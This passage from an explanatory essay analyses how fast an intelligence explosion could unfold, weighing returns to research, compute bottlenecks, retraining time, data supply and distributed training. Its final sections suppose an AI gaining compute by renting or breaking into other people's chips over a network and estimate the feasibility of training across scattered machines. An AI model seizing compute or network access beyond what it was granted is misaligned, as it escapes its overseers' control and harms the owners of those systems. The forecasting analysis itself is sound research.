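The last input, *p*, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. It is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some work and must share the compute for experiments. Each doubling now takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last, which matches the earlier formula when *p* is 1. A smaller *p* makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual. If *p* is 0.3, *r* is constant and the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take 6.5 months when *r* is 2 and 15 months when *r* is 0.7. The corresponding times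 when *p* is 1 are 3.3 and 53 months.

Davidson and Houlden also assume a ceiling on how much software can improve. Each doubling lowers *r* by the same amount, until *r* reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops. If *r* starts at the median of 1.2, it falls below 1 when software is only a sixth of the way to the ceiling, counted in doublings. Progress accelerates until then and slows afterwards.

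Davidson and Houlden estimated a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. The probabilities of compressing the same amounts into four months or less were about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" here includes recent gains from both software and compute. Together these have multiplied the effective compute used in AI development by about ten each year, so three years of progress is roughly a thousandfold increase. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone would have to make six years of progress at its recent rate in one year to produce that increase.

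Most of the 60% seems to come from the initial speed-up. With the median speed-up of eight times, software would make eight years of progress in one year even if the pace never rose again, and that is equivalent to four years of overall progress. Compressing ten years into one is much harder. According to Davidson and Houlden, it requires software to start far from its ceiling and returns to stay favourable until software is close to it.

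They tested two changes to the model. In one, developers must retrain their AI from scratch, so training has to take half as long each time the pace of software progress doubles. This uses up some of the efficiency gains, but it hardly changed the results. In the other, AI gradually speeds up research over five years before it can do all the work. The chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, partly because this version starts further from the ceiling and uses a higher *r*.

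### Guesses inside the model

One objection is that the equations make guessed numbers look precise. For example, Davidson and Houlden reached the median *r* of 1.2 by adjusting the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 several times. They doubled it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raised it to 4 to allow for improvements made after training. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers could not move on to new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns would probably have worsened by 2030.

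Each of these steps has a reason, but their sizes are partly judgement. For the doubling, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden settled on 2. Without the doubling but with the other steps, *r* is about 0.6 and progress slows from the start. They also made a separate estimate that counted only the efficiency of running models and got 1 to 2, but it leaves out the reductions for fixed hardware.

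The upper limit on efficiency gains is even more speculative. They estimated that the first AIs able to do all AI research would need 100 to a million times as much computation to train as a person uses to learn over a lifetime. They then listed ways in which human learning falls short of the ideal. Better-quality data, for example, might make learning three to 300 times as efficient. They put the total possible gain at between a million and ten thousand trillion times, far beyond any that researchers have measured so far.

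Davidson and Houlden raise the "garbage in, garbage out" objection themselves. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, say they put little faith in its specific numbers, and offer an online version where readers can enter their own. They defend only the looser conclusion that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

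This reply is reasonable, since anyone who estimates the speed of takeoff without a model is guessing the same quantities less openly. But the percentages reflect the ranges the two researchers guessed, and different guesses for *r* or the initial speed-up would change them. The threefold figure has somewhat better support than the tenfold one. It requires a sixfold gain in software progress, and most of their methods for estimating the initial speed-up gave more than that, though several of those methods consisted of asking a few AI researchers for their opinion.

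### Acceleration without infinity

In the simple formula, any *r* above 1 makes software infinitely good on a finite date. Ord shows that this results from the type of equation economists usually choose, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to some power of the current level of ability, *A*. With a slightly different equation, in which the rate is proportional to *A* log *A*, ability grows faster than any exponential but is finite on every date.

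The delay between AI generations matters more than the exact growth equation. Suppose each generation takes three months to build, and its ability, on some scale, is the square of the previous generation's. Starting from 2, ability rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year. The time ability takes to double shrinks towards zero, but ability never becomes infinite, because only four generations fit into each year. Ord proves that ability can become infinite by a finite date only if infinitely many generations come before it, so the time per generation must shrink fast enough for the total to stay finite. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on add up to two years, but the total for 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on grows without limit because those times shrink too slowly.

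Eth and Davidson argued that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion without preventing it. If software becomes 30 times as efficient to train, developers can use a threefold gain to shorten a two-month training run to about 20 days and the remaining tenfold gain to build a more powerful model. Repeating this could make training runs shorter and shorter. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a long way but expects them to reach a minimum. The trajectory he finds most plausible begins with steady exponential growth from human research. Growth accelerates as AI shortens each generation, then settles into a steady but much faster exponential, and finally levels off as AI approaches some limit.

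None of this rules out a very fast takeoff. A single generation could bring a large gain, and even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-paced progress every year. But if each generation takes at least a week, a takeoff within days would have to happen in a single generation.

Ord's analysis also implies that estimates of *r* based on a few years of data cannot show whether growth will continue to accelerate, because returns might change at higher levels of ability. And when the true value of *r* is close to the threshold, small measurement errors change the prediction completely.

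### Whether the loop sustained itself in 2026

The formula with *r* assumes that AIs do all the research, so doubling the efficiency of software doubles the amount of research. People still do part of the work, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how strong the loop is in the meantime. Progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or compute, they show, if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

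1. the return to research, or growth in the efficiency of algorithms divided by growth in research effort;
2. the response of research effort to more capable AI;
3. the response of AI capability to more efficient algorithms.

If AIs did everything and their labour rose in proportion to efficiency, the last two quantities would multiply to 1 and the test would again be whether *r* exceeds 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because each year the compute needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by a factor of three, while staff numbers and compute for experiments have each roughly tripled. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Models gain about 4.5 points on it for each doubling of training compute, and they assume that doubling the efficiency of algorithms has the same effect.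 For the self-improvement loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, or three-fifths of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain. Research also needs compute, not just engineers' time, so its output should rise by less than their productivity.

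But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the latest return would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the return has been increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is better evidence about the average return since early 2025 than about the return at the end of 2026.

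They also point out that the loop might accelerate only some abilities. AI could become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient, where results are easy to check, while improving much more slowly at work that is harder to judge. This matters for the length of a takeoff because a superintelligence must also excel at work that does little to speed up AI research. Even within AI research, progress might come in spurts. Software already running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast, and after that the parts AI cannot improve would limit overall progress.

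### Strength of feedback and length of takeoff

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the loop in terms from epidemiology. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. Similarly, an improvement in AI research ability is amplified if the further progress it produces outweighs the accompanying rise in difficulty. Burtsev's reproduction number for AI compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Applied to Davidson and Houlden's equations, it is the same quantity as *r*.

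Burtsev's model adds a delay between making an improvement and benefiting from it in later research. More money or staff can speed up progress but cannot remove this delay. If the reproduction number is 2 and improvements take six months to benefit later research, the effect of a given gain can at most double every six months, no matter how many researchers are at work. A system that has only just passed the threshold may look much like one that is improving quickly for ordinary reasons.

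Burtsev simulated the same system with five feedback strengths and a feedback delay of half a year. In the baseline, human-level AI arrived in 2050, in line with surveys of experts. Without feedback, the step from human-level AI to superintelligence took 72 years. With progressively stronger feedback, it took 53 years, 12 years, 2.7 years and about five months.

These runs are illustrations, and Burtsev does not present them as forecasts. The 72-year figure is so long because Burtsev chose to place superintelligence close to the limit of what current methods can achieve, where progress in the model has slowed to 4% of its initial rate. A breakthrough that moved the limit further away would shorten the wait. Comparing the runs is more informative because they differ only in the strength of the feedback, which nobody has measured. In the 53-year run, the reproduction number never reaches 1,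 yet feedback still saves 19 years. In the 12-year run, the number rises only slightly above 1 and falls back before AI reaches human level.

The model also bears on Hanson's point that information leaks between competitors. Burtsev shows that several companies can together pass the threshold even if each is below it alone, because an improvement at one company speeds up research at the others and some of the benefit returns to the first. In simulations, three companies that shared little took 6.1 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, while three that shared a great deal took 2.8 years, although they put 20% less effort into research.

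## Whether a fixed supply of compute would stop the acceleration

Most of the models built on returns to research treat labour as the only input to AI research. But researchers also need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. If AI takes over the thinking while the number of chips stays the same, a million AI researchers could soon have far more ideas than they have chips to test.

A million is a conservative figure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers on its own chips, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate divides the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) those chips can generate in a day, about ten trillion, by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model produces on a research task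 that would take a person a working day. It assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's systems. If it needed a thousand times as much, the central estimate would fall to 20,000.

Experiments already use most research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training runs of models it released.

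### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs that can only partly replace each other. For AI research, let *K* be compute, *L* be labour (human and AI) and *Y* be the pace of software progress. Then

*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets how much each input matters at the start, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the inputs are interchangeable. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α), and extra labour always helps, though less and less. If ρ is negative, a fixed amount of either input caps output, however much the other grows. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. It is below 1 when ρ is negative.

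If *K*, *L* and *Y* all equal 1 today and the inputs have equal weight, we can work out what happens when *L* grows without limit while *K* stays at 1. When ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero, so *Y* approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). This is the upper limit on the speed of research, however much labour is added.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Greatest possible speed |
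|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Researchers at Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon stop. They cited a study of American manufacturing that put σ at about 0.7, which implies a ceiling of roughly six times today's pace. Other estimates from the wider economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

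Once research nears its ceiling, extra AI labour adds almost nothing, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. By contrast, Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated research would be ten times as fast after about 17 months if there were no bottleneck and returns to research were as high as past data suggest. If ρ is −0.4, research never reaches that speed.

Takeoff could still be short even if research speed has a ceiling. At 32 times today's pace, ten years of software progress would take less than four months, and at 5.7 times it would take 21 months. Fitting those ten years into a single day would require research to go 3,650 times as fast as today, which is possible only if ρ is above about −0.085. Even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, reaching that speed would take about 13 million times as much labour.

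### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson, who helped build several of the growth models, calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion and answers it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

He replies in part that elasticities are hard to measure, and that economists have usually measured them where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. A takeoff could multiply AI labour by thousands or millions, and nobody has tested the formula over that range. This is a good reason to distrust the figure from manufacturing, but the true value for AI research could be either lower or higher.

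Estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods, and ρ = 0 fits long-run economic growth well. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because production methods take time to adapt. A factory that suddenly gets more workers can't use them well at first, but its managers eventually find methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. In principle, they could even replace compute entirely by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This example only illustrates the formula's limits, because AI researchers run on chips and would use far more compute this way than they saved.

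Better researchers may also matter more than additional ones. The economic data describe firms that hired more workers, whereas a takeoff would also produce smarter and faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and they concern differences between human researchers. But they suggest that researchers with good judgement get more out of each experiment. The formula misses this effect if it counts intelligence only as extra labour.

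The most important reply is that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and a fixed supply of chips can run more experiments as software becomes more efficient during a takeoff. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

Critics can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of these. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He adds that software progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, leaving room for fewer near-frontier experiments. This is evidence against the critics' view. But the number of AI researchers rose sharply over the same years, and their work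 may have made up for the drop in experiments at a rate that could not continue.

Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. With unlimited brilliant labour, a company could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, optimise every piece of code and look for new methods. He doubts that the ceiling on faster progress is below tenfold, and is somewhat doubtful that it is below thirtyfold. A critic can still accept a low ceiling, and Davidson agrees that this position is worth exploring.

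Chan and colleagues offer a related thought experiment: progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast, so a much larger and faster workforce should speed it up. But a large slowdown from losing researchers doesn't imply a large speedup from adding them. In the formula, at ρ = −0.4, cutting labour to a tenth slows progress to a quarter of its present pace, but unlimited labour speeds it up less than sixfold.

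The formula's symmetry is more of a problem for the critics. If adding labour without compute soon stops helping, then adding compute without labour must soon stop helping too. Compute for AI research has grown far faster than research staff for more than ten years, so a strongly negative ρ implies that companies should by now gain little from more chips, yet they are buying as many as they can. Critics can avoid this implication by counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because the number of those experiments has not risen sharply.

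Researchers can improve AI in several ways, including better scaffolds, better data and small experiments, and each may have its own value of ρ. They will use whichever suits abundant labour best, so a compute bottleneck stops the acceleration only if it blocks all of them.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so compute would not hold back the early stages of an explosion but might well hold back later ones. The exact value still matters early on, since with a thousand times today's labour, research would go 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if it is 0. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, where an explosion means at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

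### Two estimates from AI companies' spending

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. The easier it is to replace people with compute, the more the company will shift. If *H* is the number of staff, *w* their average wage and *r* the price of compute, the formula implies

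ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant

The slope of this line is σ. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, far above 1, so compute and labour appear to replace each other easily and a software intelligence explosion remains possible.

They then repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without a matching increase in the number of these experiments.

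The same history can support both results. Suppose, for example, that the price of compute halves relative to wages, and companies respond by using four times as much research compute per employee. A fourfold response to a twofold change in price gives a σ of 2. Now suppose that the largest training runs grew eightfold over the same period. An experiment of that size now costs four times as much relative to wages, and companies can run half as many per employee. A twofold drop in response to a fourfold rise in price gives a σ of ½. Which estimate is right depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models.

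Whitfill and Wu did not claim to know which version is right, and the data are weak for both. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This is very different from the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute was used for experiments. The level of the ratio would not affect the results if it had stayed constant, but a change over time would. Assuming a constant ratio is especially a problem for the second result, because it implies that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed, which is close to assuming the answer.

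Most of Whitfill and Wu's checks gave the same pattern. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, they got 2.30 and −0.01. But a different way of pricing compute lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as similar, but it is below 1 rather than above it. In the formula with equal weights, 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 300 times today's pace.

They also worked out that if σ is below 1, research input is bounded no matter how many AIs there are. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if each discovery made the next proportional improvement easier to find. In that case a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible. If they are right, acceleration can't continue forever, but progress could still settle at many times its present speed.

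Deliberately changing the inputs would be a better test. Cunningham and colleagues call the existing results inconclusive and suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get. An easier option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Gains that depend on scale

Whether small experiments are enough depends partly on whether the benefit of a good idea shows up in a small model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations in language models from 2012 to 2023 and measuring how much compute each one saved. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient over those years.

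Most of the tested innovations saved little compute. Together they made small models 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7 times. Including other studies' estimates for better data and other changes, the total gain was still less than 100-fold.

The missing gains seem to come from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The larger was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2023, the ratio reached 352. The other change was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more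 training data, which reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Some of the progress that researchers have credited to better algorithms came from old algorithms giving larger benefits as computers grew. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large Transformers. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs of the same scale, but not at all when compared with a simpler kind of Transformer. If this pattern continues, software progress may slow when compute stops growing. An AI confined to today's chips would keep the advantages those chips already allow, but would not get the further gains from scaling up.

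Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the lower of compute and algorithm quality. Better algorithms then help only until their quality exceeds the available compute. As a counterargument, they suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because companies were scaling up and rewarded that kind of discovery. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

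The evidence on Davidson's argument about small experiments is mixed. A researcher who tested a Transformer at only one small size would have badly underestimated it. But Gundlach and colleagues detected that its advantage grows with scale by training models of several sizes and following the trend, using models with fewer than 30 million adjustable weights, which is tiny by current standards. When they extrapolated to the training runs of 2017, they got an advantage of 77 times, fairly close to an earlier estimate of 60. So small experiments can reveal an effect that depends on scale, at least when the trend is smooth. These experiments only cover innovations up to 2023, so they omit the later gains from reinforcement learning and from models that reason at length before answering.

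### Training time as a floor

Even with plenty of chips for experiments, a full training run takes about three months. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027 because runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. A company that starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake one that started early. By the same logic, faster software progress should shorten the optimal training run.

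If every advance needs a new training run lasting weeks, a takeoff within hours is impossible. To finish a 100-day run in one hour on the same chips, training would have to become 2,400 times as efficient, and the developer would have to use the entire gain to shorten the run rather than to make the model more capable. Even if each run took half as long as the one before, ten runs would take about 200 days if the first took 100.

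In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson estimates how much retraining would delay an explosion. In his central case, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If developers must also halve training time, they need a sixth doubling to do so, and the pace of progress takes about 20% longer to double.

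This assumes that training runs have become short by the time AI does all the research. Davidson also modelled a more abrupt case, in which AI takes over the research while runs still last 100 days and software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months his equations take to reach infinity, which real systems would never reach.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
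|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If each training run takes 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and Davidson thinks it is unlikely to finish in under ten months. Even the most extreme case without retraining takes about 40 days.

The way to avoid the delay of a long training run is to improve an existing model, by giving it a better scaffold, making it run on less compute, or training its existing weights further. Chan and colleagues list repeated improvement of one model as a possible way to do this, but note that nobody knows how much improvement it can produce. A rise to superintelligence within hours would therefore require a model that already has most of what it needs in its weights, or one that can learn a great deal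 from very little computation.

### Fast reasoning and slow learning

The online essay *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) derives a much longer timeline from the same constraint. It argues that a language model may generate text at 100 to 1,000 times human speed, but it acquires deep new skills only when its developers, or other AIs, build the next model. That takes weeks or months, mostly spent waiting for computation to finish, so replacing the human researchers would save little time. Smaller models would train faster, but according to the essay, even today's largest are probably not quite capable enough to learn to run the process.

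If AI learns only as fast as companies can build models, then a large speed-up needs far more compute. The author expects growth in compute to slow after 2028 and more sharply after 2032, as the industry runs short of skilled labour and of the machines that print advanced chips. More compute must then wait for robots to build the factories:

- From 2028 to 2032, AI learns to build its own successors and can pick up any skill, slowly.
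- From 2030 to 2034, it makes robots useful for most kinds of work.
- From 2034 to 2039, robot-run industry can produce as much compute as human industry.
- From 2044 to 2050, after ten yearly doublings, it can produce about a thousand times as much.

If a thousand times as many chips could share the work efficiently, a three-month training cycle would take about two hours. At that speed, AI would do centuries of research in months and find whatever method of fast learning it still lacked.

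The author means twenty years as an upper limit and expects it to take less time. Someone could find the missing method at any time, and in the comments the author gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032. The twenty-year figure applies only if nobody finds the method sooner and "slow-learning" AIs are no better than people at looking for it.

That second condition is the weakest part of the argument. It requires that AIs thinking hundreds of times faster than people, in millions of copies, have no real advantage in inventing a better way to learn. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem, and that in some situations they predict more accurately which research ideas will succeed. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails at some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete, so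 the advantage is uneven.

Commenters on the essay also questioned the slowdown in compute. One pointed out that chip makers have new designs planned, Google and Chinese firms make chips too, and manufacturers will try not to repeat past shortages of factory space. The author replied that transistors are no longer shrinking much, so total output depends on the number of chip-printing machines. Others expected investors to pay for robot factories well before robots became profitable, as they did with data centres, and thought this would bring the later dates forward by a few years.

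### Hardware overhang and the supply of new chips

The same author thinks existing compute would be enough for a takeoff once somebody found the right method. People call this a hardware overhang, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines as an abundance of cheap and powerful hardware for running AI. The later the crucial software is developed, the more chips there will be to run it. With a large overhang, the first capable AI can run in enormous numbers from the start, without a delay while factories are built. A large overhang would also let smaller organisations build a superintelligence, in the worst case on a single personal computer.

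The estimate that OpenAI's chips could run 20 million AI researchers suggests a lot of spare compute for running AIs, but it doesn't show that there is spare compute for testing their ideas. If experiments have to be large, OpenAI could have far more AI researchers than it could use.

The workforce must also keep growing for progress to keep accelerating. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this with a fixed stock of chips. AI can contribute more to research by learning to do more of the tasks involved, or by doing each task with less compute. Tadepalli shows that an explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If AI only learns new tasks, it has to spread the same chips over more work, and if it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that only people can do limit progress.

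Using recent data, Tadepalli estimated the return to research at 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both must exceed 1, and the efficiency estimate barely does, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth where efficiency improved most slowly and in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest. The model deliberately leaves out compute for experiments and for training. A shortage of either could also stop the acceleration, so 49% is probably too high if those bottlenecks are real.

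Companies could also get more chips during a takeoff. According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At that rate, capacity would grow about elevenfold during a two-year takeoff, which would matter a great deal, but it would grow by only about 10% in a month and 0.3% in a day.

Larger expansions of compute take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between deciding to build a data centre and finishing it. OpenAI's stock of compute, worth over $15 billion at the time, had been growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

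Power, cooling and construction can delay progress even when the software is ready. Burtsev simulated the same software trajectory with different amounts of spare infrastructure. Infrastructure caused no delay when there was plenty to spare, but too little of it delayed both human-level AI and superintelligence, even though the feedback between better AI and faster research was just as strong.

Over hours or days, the world's supply of chips is effectively fixed, so an AI could get more compute only by taking chips from other uses. Its developer might reassign chips that were serving customers. If half the company's chips were serving customers and the other half doing research, moving them all to research would double its research compute once. Any further increase would have to come from other people's chips, which the AI would have to rent or break into over a network.

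## What internet access, data and real-world tests would add

A network connection could give an AI text to learn from, other machines to run on, and contact with people and laboratory instruments. Kruel's early wording specified an AI that ran at human speed and had a 100-gigabit connection, more than a thousand times as fast as a typical home user's upload speed. But a mind running at human speed could use almost none of the data such a connection delivers.

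### Downloading and learning

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each. A 100-gigabit line carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, so it could deliver them in 80 minutes. The tokens amount to about 11 trillion words, and someone reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need about 85,000 years to read them. An AI reading at that speed would finish about 0.006% of the text in five years.

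An AI reading at a thousand times human speed would still need 85 years to read all the text. A million copies reading at human speed could divide it among themselves and finish in a month, but each would have read only a millionth of it. Getting all of it into a single model requires training the model on it.

Training takes in text much faster than a person can read, but far more slowly than a 100-gigabit line can deliver it. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model with 535 billion weights that the organisation Open Athena began training in August 2026. It planned to use 18 trillion tokens over about three months. The line could deliver those tokens in 96 minutes, so the training takes over a thousand times as long as the download. On average, the run uses text at about 74 megabits a second, which a good home connection could supply.

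An AI can also look things up without training on them. Searching for a paper takes seconds and can save days of work, so an AI researcher with no access to the literature would be at a serious disadvantage. But human researchers and many AI agents already have this access, so the current pace of research already includes its benefit, and internet access would not speed research up further.

### How much text is left

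Developers have already taken a great deal of training text from the public web. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the public stock of human-written text is about 300 trillion usable tokens, after allowing for quality and for training on the same text more than once. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If past trends continued, developers would be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

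Open Athena's 18 trillion tokens are about 6% of the central estimate, so a model like theirs could in principle learn from about 17 times as much text. The line could deliver all of it in 27 hours, but training the same model on it with the same chips would take about four years. The unused text is also probably less useful per word, since developers try to pick the best text first.

When new human text runs short, developers can look for private text, use other data such as video, or have models write new examples. An article in Silicon Canals points out that training on the same books again adds no new human observations. Text written by a model doesn't add any either if the model only rephrases what it has already learned, although a clearer explanation can make a fact easier to learn.

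Developers already mix synthetic text into training. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, ended the training of a 72-billion-weight model with about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality data, about a fifth of it synthetic web text. The model improved on harder tests and got slightly worse on some easier ones. The data also included instructions, code and mathematics, so we can't tell from the result how much the synthetic text contributed.

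Tasks with checkable answers are a more promising source, because checking adds information the model lacked about whether its answers were right. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, a run in which more than 800 computers helped to train a model on automatically scored attempts at problems. The developers discarded groups of attempts that gave the model nothing to learn from, such as those in which every attempt at a problem got the same score. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as training on them.

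An AI that wrote its own training tasks would need to write ones it could solve only some of the time, and it would need a reliable way to check its answers to each one. If it could do this, it could use compute to generate training data without the internet. A shortage of human text would then slow it mainly in subjects where a program cannot check the answers.

### Training on scattered computers

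An AI that cannot get more chips in its own data centre might use computers elsewhere. How much they help depends on the job, and training is harder to spread across them than other work.

One obstacle is memory. While a model trains, the chips must store each weight along with several other numbers used to adjust it, which takes 16 bytes per weight in a common set-up. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) puts the total for Open Athena's 535-billion-weight model at almost 8.6 terabytes for this alone. A B200, one of NVIDIA's leading chips, has about 200 gigabytes of memory available, so more than 40 of them must share the model during training. Running the finished model requires storing only the weights, which would fit on six B200s at two bytes each.

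Chips that share a model must also exchange data constantly. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, compare the available links. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same data centre exchange tens of gigabytes a second. Ordinary internet connections carry hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousandth of the rate between those servers. A round trip takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds over the internet, compared with a few millionths of a second inside a data centre.

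The simplest way to divide the work is for each site to keep a full copy of the model and train it on different text. After every step, the sites exchange their proposed changes to all the weights so that the copies stay identical. Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way if each site had a home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the run needs about 235,000 of them, so training would take about 5,000 years. If every site had Kruel's 100-gigabit line, each exchange would take seven minutes and the run a little over three years.

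The sites must also wait for one another, so a fault at one can stop them all. Even in a purpose-built cluster, Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. Chips working in lockstep spent only 40% of their time on useful training, even when the system could carry on without the failed ones. Dividing the chips into 16 groups that did not wait for one another raised that share to 86%.

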